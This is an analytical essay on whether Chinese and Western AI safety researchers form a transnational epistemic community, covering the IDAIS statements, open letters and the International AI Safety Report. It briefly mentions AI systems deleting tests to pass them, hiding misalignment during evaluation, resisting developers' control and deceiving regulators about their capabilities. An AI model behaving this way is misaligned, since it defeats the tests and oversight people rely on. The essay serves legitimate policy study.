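# Chinese and Other Non-Western AI Safety Researchers in a Transnational Expert Network

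## What makes a research network an epistemic community

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Scholars of international relations use the term to explain why governments sometimes cooperate on problems that few politicians understand in detail, such as the thinning of the ozone layer or the control of nuclear weapons. AI safety researchers may also fit the term. They work in the United States, Britain, Canada, China, Singapore, India and elsewhere, and since 2023 some of them have signed declarations and written reports with colleagues in other countries. Whether they form one community, several or none depends on what the definition requires and what evidence could show that they meet it.

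### What AI safety researchers study

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems. Harm can come from misuse, when a person deliberately uses a system to do damage, such as breaking into a hospital's computers; from malfunction, when a system fails at its job; or from loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop a system. Researchers who worry about loss of control usually also worry about misalignment, when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. In a minor case, a coding program told to make a set of tests pass might delete the tests. A similar fault would be much harder to fix in a far more capable system that could conceal what it was doing, so much of the research concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

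Most of this work is technical. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sorts papers on alignment (keeping a system's behaviour compatible with human values) into four areas: training models on people's ratings of their answers, attacking models to find out how they fail (red-teaming), tracing the computations inside them, and testing how they perform on inputs unlike their training data.

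The boundaries of the AI safety field are disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest definition, that a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They find this definition in tension with how many people in the field describe their own work. Under it, someone who studies bias in hiring software is an AI safety researcher, though many people who do that work call it AI ethics. The size of the "AI safety community" therefore depends on how the field is defined, even before one considers China.

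### Haas's definition

The standard account of epistemic communities comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), Haas objected that many theories of international relations presume a government knows its own interests, when on technical problems it often does not. Leaders who face an unfamiliar danger, typically after a shock or crisis, turn to specialists, whose account of causes and effects can change what the government sees as its interests. Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists, but they have four things in common.

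Principled beliefs are shared values that give members a reason to act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report on where AI researchers around the world agree, rejects the picture of AI as an adversarial race between global powers, arguing that it serves no nation's population. Causal beliefs are shared views of what produces a problem and what would reduce it. Many AI safety researchers believe that an advanced system may hide its misalignment during testing. If they are right, passing a test is weak grounds for releasing the system, so this causal belief leads to a view about policy.

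Notions of validity are the standards members use to judge whether a claim is well supported. Haas stressed that these standards are internal to the group and doubted that outsiders could always apply them. Navaie describes one such standard in AI safety. Ordinary AI research rewards good average performance, but a safety claim has to hold in the worst case, so the 0.1 per cent of cases that fail matter more than a 99.9 per cent success rate. Researchers do not necessarily meet their own standards. In a pilot, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations or the remaining risks. The sample was small and coded by one person, but even the upper end of Navaie's margin of error, about 28 per cent, would make independent checking uncommon.

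The last element, a common policy enterprise, is a set of shared practices directed at a set of policy problems, presumably because members believe this will improve human welfare. The Singapore contributors engaged in such a practice when they agreed on research priorities and presented them to governments.

A group that lacks some of these elements is something else, and Haas drew a figure to show what. Its two grids combine like this:

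| Group | Principled beliefs | Causal beliefs | Knowledge base | Policy interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Shared | Shared | Consensual | Shared |
| Discipline or profession | Not shared | Shared | Consensual | Not shared |
| Interest group or social movement | Shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Bureaucratic agency | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Not shared |

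In Haas's example, economists as a whole are a profession, but Keynesians might be an epistemic community because they promote particular policies based on particular beliefs. By the same reasoning, machine-learning researchers in general are not an epistemic community, because they share methods but no commitment about what governments should do.

An epistemic community is hard to tell from an interest group from the outside, since both lobby. Haas distinguishes them by how they would respond to evidence that undermined their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate, while an interest group would carry on. His example is whaling, where the scientists who studied whales were a separate group from both the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners. Bureaucracies also differ from epistemic communities, because they work largely to preserve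 their missions and budgets. An official can still belong to an epistemic community if the community's beliefs, rather than the agency's budget, explain the official's actions.

### How a national community spreads

Haas wrote that epistemic communities "need not be transnational", and that their members need not meet regularly in any formal way. Chinese AI safety researchers could therefore form one community and Western researchers another, each advising its own governments.

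A community gains reach when it crosses borders. Haas thought that the ideas of a national group travel through conferences, journals, joint research and informal contact. A government or an international organisation may then adopt them, and its officials pass them on to officials elsewhere. Because a wider network can try to persuade many governments at once, he expected its influence to be "much more sustained and intense" than that of a national group. Adler and Haas (1992), in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program*, add that influence persists mainly through the institutions a community helps to create. Such institutions, including treaty bodies, can continue after the ministers who were persuaded to set them up have left office.

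Haas wrote that if experts in different countries share a policy agenda and work together without any material interest binding them, this would strongly suggest that a transnational community exists. If money, trade and a common employer cannot explain the collaboration, shared belief is the best explanation left. Material motives are difficult to rule out for AI, since researchers on both sides of the Pacific earn citations and jobs by publishing together. But the rivalry between their governments also gives them reasons to stay apart, and collaboration is much better evidence of shared belief when it disadvantages the participants than when it benefits them.

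Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, shows how much a national community can achieve. No leader had experienced a war between two nuclear powers, so their expectations of one depended on theories and models, which American arms control experts supplied. Many of these experts argued that missile defences could make both sides less safe, because each side would build more missiles in response to the other's defences. The American government based its negotiations with the Soviet Union on the experts' ideas. The ideas spread to the Soviet side, and in 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defences. Americans and Soviets did not have to belong to a single community for this to happen, and Haas, referring to Adler's study, speaks of an American community and a Soviet one.

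Adler also found that the American community was a collection of factions that held common ground against outside rivals. That is a fairly low bar for coherence, and AI safety researchers could meet it even while disagreeing about how soon dangerous systems will arrive or which technical method is most promising.

The case suggests that when Chinese and Western experts agree, their shared view may have started with one country's experts and spread through that country's government. Such agreement would be evidence of diffusion, not yet of common membership. To tell the two apart, it helps to know whether the experts on the receiving side held the belief before their government had reason to want it, and whether they later developed it in their own ways.

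### Criticisms of the concept

*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) gathers other scholars' objections to the concept. David Toke and Ronald Krebs thought the influence of these communities was overstated, since experts may lack access to decision-makers or lose the argument to someone more convincing. Toke also doubted that experts handle uncertain crises better than governments do. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop argued that experts succeed only as part of a political coalition, and so bargain like everyone else. Dunlop also complained that Haas never made clear which of his four elements best explains what a community wants.

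Krebs's remaining objection is difficult to answer in the case of AI. He suggested that members may be seeking their own professional advantage, or may simply reflect their domestic culture and their country's strategic interest. A Chinese scientist who calls for international limits on frontier AI while American companies lead the field may be speaking as a scientist, or for a country that would gain if the leader slowed down. An American scientist who wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips raises the same doubt, and neither scientist's statements are enough to resolve it.

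Cross replied that epistemic communities should be classed as strong or weak, rather than simply as present or absent, and that the strong ones are cohesive. Cross proposed judging cohesion by how members are selected and trained, how often they meet and the quality of those meetings, and how far they share professional norms and a culture. Members may work in government, and a government may even bring them together; Cross notes that the American government initially selected Adler's arms controllers. The important question is whether the group then begins to act independently. For example, when senior military officials in the European Union received firm instructions from their capitals that would break an existing consensus, they often stayed away from the meeting and sent deputies to read the instructions out.

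Cross also argued that expertise need not be scientific, so diplomats, judges and soldiers can belong to an epistemic community. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this broader definition and counts military strategists and civilian leaders among possible members. However, including more kinds of people makes it easier to classify a group as an epistemic community and makes that classification less informative.

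### Does AI safety already have one?

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), an ethnographic study by Ahmed and colleagues, argues that several overlapping groups have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". It traces the community's ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future; and the study of threats to humanity's existence. The study examines four activities through which members build the community and produce its knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. These activities reinforce one another. For example, a student joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career in AI because of them, and eventually helps shape how companies and policymakers think. Money also helped build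 the community, notably from the fund that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried backed before his exchange went bankrupt in 2022. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives a compatible account, in which researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities.

Ahmed and colleagues define an epistemic community more loosely than Haas does. They require clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge, but do not separately require causal beliefs or a policy enterprise. They also describe a Western setting, in which the imagined student attends an American university and the policymakers are "on both sides of the Atlantic". A researcher in Beijing who came to the subject through a computer science department might accept the same causal beliefs and tests of evidence without ever having encountered the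 community's moral outlook.

In his work on pollution in the Mediterranean, Haas treated some natural scientists as allies of an ecological epistemic community rather than members, because they sided with it and agreed with part of its causal analysis but did not share its full set of beliefs. Whether Chinese researchers are members or allies therefore depends on how much the community's principled beliefs must include. If they must include longtermism, few researchers outside the English-speaking world are likely to qualify, and many Western academics would be excluded too. If it is enough to believe that no country should risk catastrophe for the sake of a lead, the community could be far wider than the one Ahmed and colleagues describe. Haas's definition fits this less demanding reading better, because it requires only shared values that give members a reason to act, not a complete moral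 philosophy.

### What the evidence can show

Haas called his research method "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher finds a community's members, for example among the experts who draft background reports or brief diplomats, then reads their early publications, testimony and speeches, and compares countries where they were active with countries where they were not. AI safety is too young a field for anyone to do all of this from public sources, which mostly provide evidence of signatures, joint work and shared concepts.

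Signing a declaration, such as those from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings, shows that a person will publicly stand behind the text. But the signature may reflect little more than courtesy, since guests do not like to refuse a respected host and a vague text is easy to sign. It is stronger evidence of conviction if the text is specific, and stronger still if the signatory had already argued for the same thing in their own country.

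Joint work is a stronger tie, because co-authors have to accept each other's methods, at least for the result they publish together. But career incentives could also explain it. A famous co-author brings readers, and Haas acknowledged that funding and prospects of promotion influence what researchers choose to study. He still expected the beliefs of a real community to outweigh such pressures, and cited atmospheric scientists employed by industry who stood by their findings on ozone against their company's immediate interests. A count of papers with both Chinese and Western authors cannot identify cases where beliefs outweighed incentives.

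Official joint work may also be directed by states. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated the members of an advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy. A Chinese nominee's presence shows that Beijing was willing to send someone, and perhaps that experts can discuss the evidence together. It is almost no evidence of a common policy enterprise.

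Shared concepts are the most suggestive evidence of an epistemic community, but also the easiest to misread. If researchers in Beijing and California both write about loss of control, they may hold the same causal belief, or they may have reacted independently to the same facts. Translation makes comparison harder because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Haas suggested comparing the variables and equations in experts' models. Agreement at that level of detail is harder to attribute to coincidence, though experts can still reach it by reading the same papers.

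All three kinds of evidence depend on classifying researchers as Chinese or Western. The simplest method is to use the institution listed under an author's name, but this misplaces the many Chinese-born researchers who work in the West. Suppose two people study together at Tsinghua University in Beijing, then one moves to Stanford while the other stays. Their joint paper counts as a bridge between China and the West, although what they have in common may come from having studied together. If the Stanford researcher writes a paper with a colleague from Texas, it counts as purely Western. Sorting by birthplace would be no better, because it would treat someone who emigrated from China at age six as representing China. Papers also do not record where their authors were born, so analysts would have to guess from surnames.

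There is a reason to classify researchers by institution: Haas's theory is about experts whose advice a government listens to, and a professor at Stanford is not well placed to advise Beijing. But that professor may still talk every week to old classmates who are. Haas thought national communities become transnational through this kind of informal contact, and a count of institutions misses it.

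## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known joint statements by Chinese and Western AI scientists come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of closed meetings that began in October 2023. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first one. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, was the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. They and their guests met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and published a statement on 31 October, the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit.

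The conveners wanted a shared understanding of the risks that could inform talks between governments, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research centre, CHAI. IDAIS is a Track II dialogue, a meeting of experts from different countries who do not represent their governments.

### How the meetings work

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped to develop the first meeting with FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, and then founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series. FAR.AI writes in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* that the forum began as its project and became independent in the second half of 2024. The forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. It works with partners for each meeting: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence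 (BAAI) in Beijing, the Berggruen Institute in Venice, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory in Shanghai, and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative in London.

It is less clear how people come to be invited. The series' home page, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, names the signatories of the first four statements but gives no criteria for choosing guests. The hosts seem to influence who is invited. At the Beijing dialogue, three of the 13 signatories from Chinese institutions held posts at BAAI, and at the Shanghai dialogue, five of the 15 worked at one of the two host institutes. Heide had also studied how to run such events. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) compiled best practices from comparable past events, the literature on Track II diplomacy and their own experience.

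In Beijing, the participants spent the first day on technical and policy discussions and agreed on a text. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In Venice, the scientists also worked out their statement before the policymakers arrived. This order makes it less likely that officials wrote the conclusions, though scientists who expect to meet officials may well write with them in mind.

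Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the participants drafted and signed the statement over three days in London. They seem to have worked in English, since Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), which prints both versions, labels the English one the original and the Chinese one the official translation. The stakes are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English version, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. This is probably a translator's slip, but it suggests that the signatories agreed on an argument and a set of requests without checking every figure in both languages.

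### Five statements, from Oxford to London

The Oxford signatories first warned about misuse. They wrote that users could easily get around the safety filters on existing models, and that models might soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They warned that future systems might also escape human control. They concluded that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version uses "will" instead of "may".

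They asked governments to make developers register any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits. They also wanted governments to define red lines (behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should have) and to immediately shut down any system that crossed one. They said developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

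When CHAI released the text, the four conveners stressed different things. Zhang called for heavy investment in safety research, and Yao for working together as a global community. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate safety before training a system, and Russell added that if they could not, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." But all four had signed the text, which would let regulators hold back a model until its developer satisfied them.

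The Oxford text did not say what the red lines should be. The participants in Beijing supplied a list in March 2024, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- Replication or improvement: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create a system of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance.
- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
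- Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood of crossing any of the other lines.

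Enforcing the other lines depends on the one against deception, because a regulator's test of whether a model can copy itself is worthless if the model can hide the ability. The lines on copying and cyberattacks forbid an ability, which a laboratory can test for before release, while the line on power seeking forbids conduct, so a system crosses it only by doing something. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" are open to interpretation. The signatories knew this, since they asked for methods that would make the lines testable before any system was likely to cross them. Some of that work followed in China, where a group at Fudan University tested whether existing models could copy themselves.

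The claim about risk had hardly changed since Oxford: misuse and loss of control could bring catastrophe, and the danger would grow as AI approached or passed human intelligence. The enforcement proposals went much further. A country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its AI rules, and developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines, if possible with quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who took part, found "remarkable agreement" on the red lines, Silicon UK reported.

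In Venice that September, the signatories considered how to verify that countries were keeping their promises. They argued that nobody had yet developed the science needed to control very advanced AI, which might arrive at any time. They called for an international body to bring together national safety authorities and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of precautions. They also called for a "safety assurance framework", under which testing gets stricter as a model approaches a red line. Above a warning threshold, a developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the design is unlikely to cause harm, as engineers in other dangerous industries already do.

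The Venice statement added to the earlier ones a call for research into verification, meaning ways for one state to check another's claims about its AI systems without seeing its secrets, for example through audit records or mechanisms built into AI chips. Without verification, an agreement between China and the United States would be worth little, because each would suspect the other of cheating. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, called the Venice text the first consensus between leading scientists of East and West on regulating AI as a global public good. However, the Oxford signatories had used the phrase "global public good" eleven months earlier, and both earlier statements had proposed regulation.

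The Shanghai statement of July 2025 is narrower and more alarmed in tone. It focuses on deception, and its central claim is that certain existing models are both able and inclined to work against their developers' attempts to control them. The signatories supported this claim with examples and case studies. The *Special Edition* from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, identifies the claim about current systems as the main change from earlier statements, which had placed most of the risk in the future.

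They called for developers to be required to test their models for safety before release and monitor them afterwards. They also asked countries to agree on red lines that others could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards, and researchers to work on systems that are safe by design rather than adding safeguards at the end. NetEase, a Chinese news portal, gives further details, including third-party assessments and a way to switch a model off at any time. The Shanghai red lines concerned actions that an AI system must never take, whereas most of the earlier Beijing lines concerned what a system must not be able to do or help others to do. As models become more capable, rules against dangerous behaviour are easier to keep than rules against dangerous ability.

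In April 2026, at the Royal Society in London, the participants wrote mainly about people who misuse AI. They argued that finding a flaw in well-defended software and turning it into a working attack once took specialists weeks, but some frontier systems could now do it in hours, so anyone with access to one had, in effect, a specialist team. They predicted that within a year non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had had. These actors included individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The signatories feared attacks on hospitals, water supplies, power grids, financial markets and air traffic control, and thought some damage was already likely. A similar change was happening more slowly in biology, as AI systems came to outperform experts with doctorates on tasks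 relevant to designing pathogens.

On cyberattacks, the signatories wanted governments and developers to set capability thresholds in a legal compact, not only voluntary promises. A model above a threshold would undergo testing and, if necessary, have its release delayed. In the meantime, trusted defenders would get early access so that they could fix the flaws the model found. Delay matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a developer cannot take them back. The signatories also wanted countries to share warnings of attacks, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. On biology, their requests included mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and the removal of the most dangerous material from the training data for open-weight models.

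The London text omits two earlier requests, the red lines and the demand that a third of research spending go to safety. Its description of what frontier systems can do nevertheless comes close to saying that they have crossed the Beijing red line on cyberattacks. Loss of control, the main concern of the Shanghai statement, appears only as one of the later dangers for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning. The focus on terrorists and criminals is also politically convenient, because Washington and Beijing both have reason to fear them and neither has to give up its own military hackers to act against them.

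Haas expected an epistemic community to follow the evidence, and these changes only partly show the IDAIS signatories doing so. They have revised their claims as new findings came in, but each time they have described the danger as nearer or more concrete. They have not yet had to respond to evidence that they were wrong. The London prediction about cyberattacks may change that, because outsiders can check it in the spring of 2027.

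### Who signed

The lists for the first four statements show how large the group is and who keeps coming back:

| Statement | Chinese institutions | Western institutions | Other | Total | Had signed an earlier statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 4 | 14 | 1 | 19 | – |
| Beijing, 2024 | 13 | 10 | 1 | 24 | 11 |
| Venice, 2024 | 11 | 18 | 2 | 31 | 16 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 15 | 17 | 0 | 32 | 21 |
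| Different people across all four | 25 | 30 | 3 | 58 | – |
| People who signed three or four | 6 | 8 | 0 | 14 | – |

"Other" means two people from Singapore and one from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Four people are listed without an institution, and the table groups them by their careers. Chen Xin, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich who signed three times, counts as Western. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Zhang Ya-Qin and the Berkeley professor Dawn Song as signing in Venice, and McGurk as signing in Oxford and Beijing, but the lists on IDAIS's home page do not include these signatures. If they are real, 16 people signed at least three times, rather than 14.

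The four statements carry 106 signatures from 58 people, 30 of whom signed only once. Two of the 14 regular signatories, Heide and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, come from the organisations that set up the series. Six come from Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang HongJiang of BAAI, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the public policy scholar Xue Lan of Tsinghua and the former diplomat Fu Ying. The claim that Chinese AI scientists have repeatedly endorsed these warnings, read strictly, therefore rests on the four of these six who are computer scientists, all of them senior.

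Chinese participation looks a little stronger when the less frequent signatories are included. In Shanghai, eight of the 15 signatories from Chinese institutions were new, compared with three of the 17 from Western ones. The Western group was mostly settled by then, but the Chinese group was still growing. Some of the newcomers do technical safety research, such as Pan Xudong, who worked on the Fudan experiments. But location also affects the numbers. More people from Chinese institutions signed at each of the two meetings in China than at either of the two in Europe, and attending a local meeting shows less commitment than flying to Venice.

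Haas's definition sets no minimum size, and a small group has an advantage in cohesion. Fourteen people have negotiated three or four texts together in under two years, so they do well on Cross's tests of cohesion, at least on how often they meet. According to Tsinghua IIIS, all four founders also signed the London statement, so Yao, Bengio and Russell have now signed all five statements.

### Open letters

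Other appeals about AI risk have collected signatures online, without a meeting. At least three had identifiable signatories from Chinese institutions. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi signed it. The Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025 asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. The initial signatories listed in its *Individual Signatories* include Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and founder of the AI company Zhipu, now Z.ai, and Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI.

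All four of these people have also signed at least one IDAIS statement, so these letters don't show support among Chinese scientists beyond the small circle the meetings had already reached. But Zhang and Zeng signed the extinction statement five months before the Oxford meeting, when they had no host to please, which makes it hard to dismiss their Oxford signatures as courtesy.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Zeng Yi was listed as a signatory. Anyone could add a name through a web form, and early versions of the list included false signatures, including one in the name of Xi Jinping. The list alone is therefore weak evidence that Zeng signed, but Zeng's name is more credible than most because Zeng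 signed the extinction statement two months later.

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that more than a thousand people signed, including Bengio, Hinton and Russell. The IDAIS statements are milder, asking for conditions on development, and sometimes for delay, but never for a general halt. Bengio and Russell evidently accept a stronger policy than the IDAIS statements contain, and so did Zeng, if the list on the pause letter is right. The joint texts include only what everyone in the room could sign, so they may be a good deal weaker than some signatories' own views.

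### Do a few eminent signatures count for much?

One objection to IDAIS is that a few famous scientists cannot speak for a field, and the lists of signatories partly support it. No one from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek signed any of the first four statements. IAPS, an American research institute, knew of fewer warnings about catastrophe from leaders of Chinese AI companies than from their American counterparts, even counting the corporate signatures on the Beijing statement. Those signatories included Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. Their signatures show that some people in Chinese industry are concerned about AI risk, but not how widespread that concern is.

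The objection matters less for Haas's theory than it would for an opinion poll, because an epistemic community, such as Haas's Keynesians, does not have to represent its whole discipline. Even if most Chinese machine-learning researchers had never heard of IDAIS, the 25 signatories could still belong to a transnational community. That community would be small, and it would be fragile because it would depend on people near the end of their careers. Hinton was 77 when he signed in Shanghai, and Yao was 78.

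The complaint that signatories give up little by signing is harder to answer. The Beijing signatories called on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance signed, but nothing in the statement binds their companies to spend that much. Signing in Beijing did not require defying the state either. A press summary in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* took the presence of Chinese officials as a sign of "tacit official endorsement". Scientists who sign a text that the government seems to like may believe all of it, but their signatures alone cannot prove that.

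Some evidence suggests that a signature carries weight. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the Shanghai meeting that his laboratory co-hosted, but he did not sign the statement, although two of his researchers did. Whatever the reason, attending did not automatically mean signing. Some of the requests would also disadvantage the signatories' own countries. Chinese companies have released many of the leading open-weight models, so the London proposal to delay such releases would affect China heavily. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin still signed it, which counts against the suspicion that Chinese scientists support international limits only to slow down the Americans.

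The organisers reply that the statements do have effects. Zhang Ya-Qin said after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used them as a "critical and credible source of references" for policy (FAR.AI, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024), though as a founder he is not a neutral judge. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with no obvious stake in the series, makes a similar point in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), which names the Oxford and Beijing statements among unofficial efforts that informed later official negotiations. In these passages, neither Zhang nor the ITU identifies a specific rule that a government took from a statement, which would be much better evidence.

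IDAIS cannot have introduced the Chinese government to the idea of losing control of AI. In July 2023, three months before the Oxford meeting, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that humanity must keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements on AI risk compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, includes the remark. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi had signed the extinction statement two months before Zhang Jun spoke, so at least two of the Chinese scientists had taken a public position before their government took this one at the Security Council. This counts against the suspicion that they were merely repeating an official line.

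Supporters of the meetings often compare them with the Pugwash conferences. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to warn of the danger of nuclear weapons, and in 1957 a small group met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Gardels, a senior adviser to the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting, credits the conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Gardels says about thirty scientists attended the first conference, roughly as many as signed in Venice or Shanghai, so a small meeting may still have a large effect. That effect may take a long time, since the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came 15 years after the first conference and IDAIS is three years old.

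Adler's history of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty suggests a more modest role for such meetings. Pugwash could have been one of the channels through which American ideas about missile defence reached the Soviet side, even if it did not produce those ideas. IDAIS may likewise help beliefs that developed elsewhere spread between countries.

Gardels also argues that only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside can counter the companies and governments racing to develop it. Most of the IDAIS signatories fit that description, but at least six of the 58 worked for or advised companies that build large AI models, including Zhipu, ByteDance, Anthropic and xAI. The Pugwash scientists needed to persuade only governments, which owned the nuclear weapons. Because the most capable AI systems belong mainly to companies, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would restrain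 those companies only if each government could also control its own industry.

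## The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus

The IDAIS statements call on governments to act. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus are longer documents that describe what researchers from many countries, including China and the United States, accept as known about advanced AI and what they think still needs study. Contributors can find much more to object to in a long technical text than in a one-page appeal, so their acceptance of it is better evidence of shared beliefs, provided that they had some power to change the wording.

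### Who controls the Report's text

The countries at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and the British government asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. According to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), two lead writers, three chapter leads and 28 other writers produced its drafts, and outside specialists commented on the early ones. A combined draft then went to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers incorporated comments "where appropriate".

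The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the rulebook for the first edition, gives the chair the final decision on scope, choice of writers and wording. The panel must meet at least twice to comment on drafts. If its members cannot agree, the chair decides, and anyone who still objects may have the objection printed in a footnote or appendix. For the second edition, Bengio kept ultimate responsibility and the writing team had full discretion over the content.

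| Role, 2026 edition | Total | Chinese institutions | Other non-Western | Power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 0 | 0 | Final responsibility |
| Writers of all ranks | 33 | 1 | 0 | Draft it and decide which comments to take up |
| Senior advisers | 24 | 2 | 2 | Comment |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | 1 | 15 | Comment |
| Reviewing companies and civil society groups | 48 | 0 | About 12 | Comment |

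These counts classify people by institution, and panel members by nominating country. They treat Latin America, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as non-Western, and Israel and Ukraine as Western. By this count, non-Western countries account for half the seats on the panel, which can only advise, and one of the 34 posts with control over the text, held by Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI. The two Chinese senior advisers are Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes China's panel member, Zeng Yi, in its author list. All three had already signed several IDAIS statements, so the Report adds very little to the number of Chinese scientists on record.

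The Chinese share of the writing has also shrunk. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) lists 16 writers, of whom two, Ng and a researcher at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, were at Chinese institutions. Five of the 12 language systems that the 2026 report gives as examples come from Chinese developers, but none of those developers is among the 18 companies that reviewed the draft.

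The panel includes government officials as well as scientists. The UK government's July 2025 list of panel members, *International AI Safety Report*, shows that China nominated a professor, France nominated its national coordinator for AI, and Kenya and Nigeria chose people who work for ministries. Members also agree to promote the findings in their own countries. Haas expected a community's ideas to spread in much the same way, but some of these members already work for the governments they are supposed to inform.

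### What the writers treat as known

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories:

- Malicious use: people employ AI for fraud and other crime, for manipulating opinion, for cyberattacks, or for making biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions: a system invents facts or writes faulty code, for example. The writers also put loss of control here.
- Systemic risks: harm comes from widespread use rather than from a single attack or failure. The 2026 edition covers lost jobs and the weakening of people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

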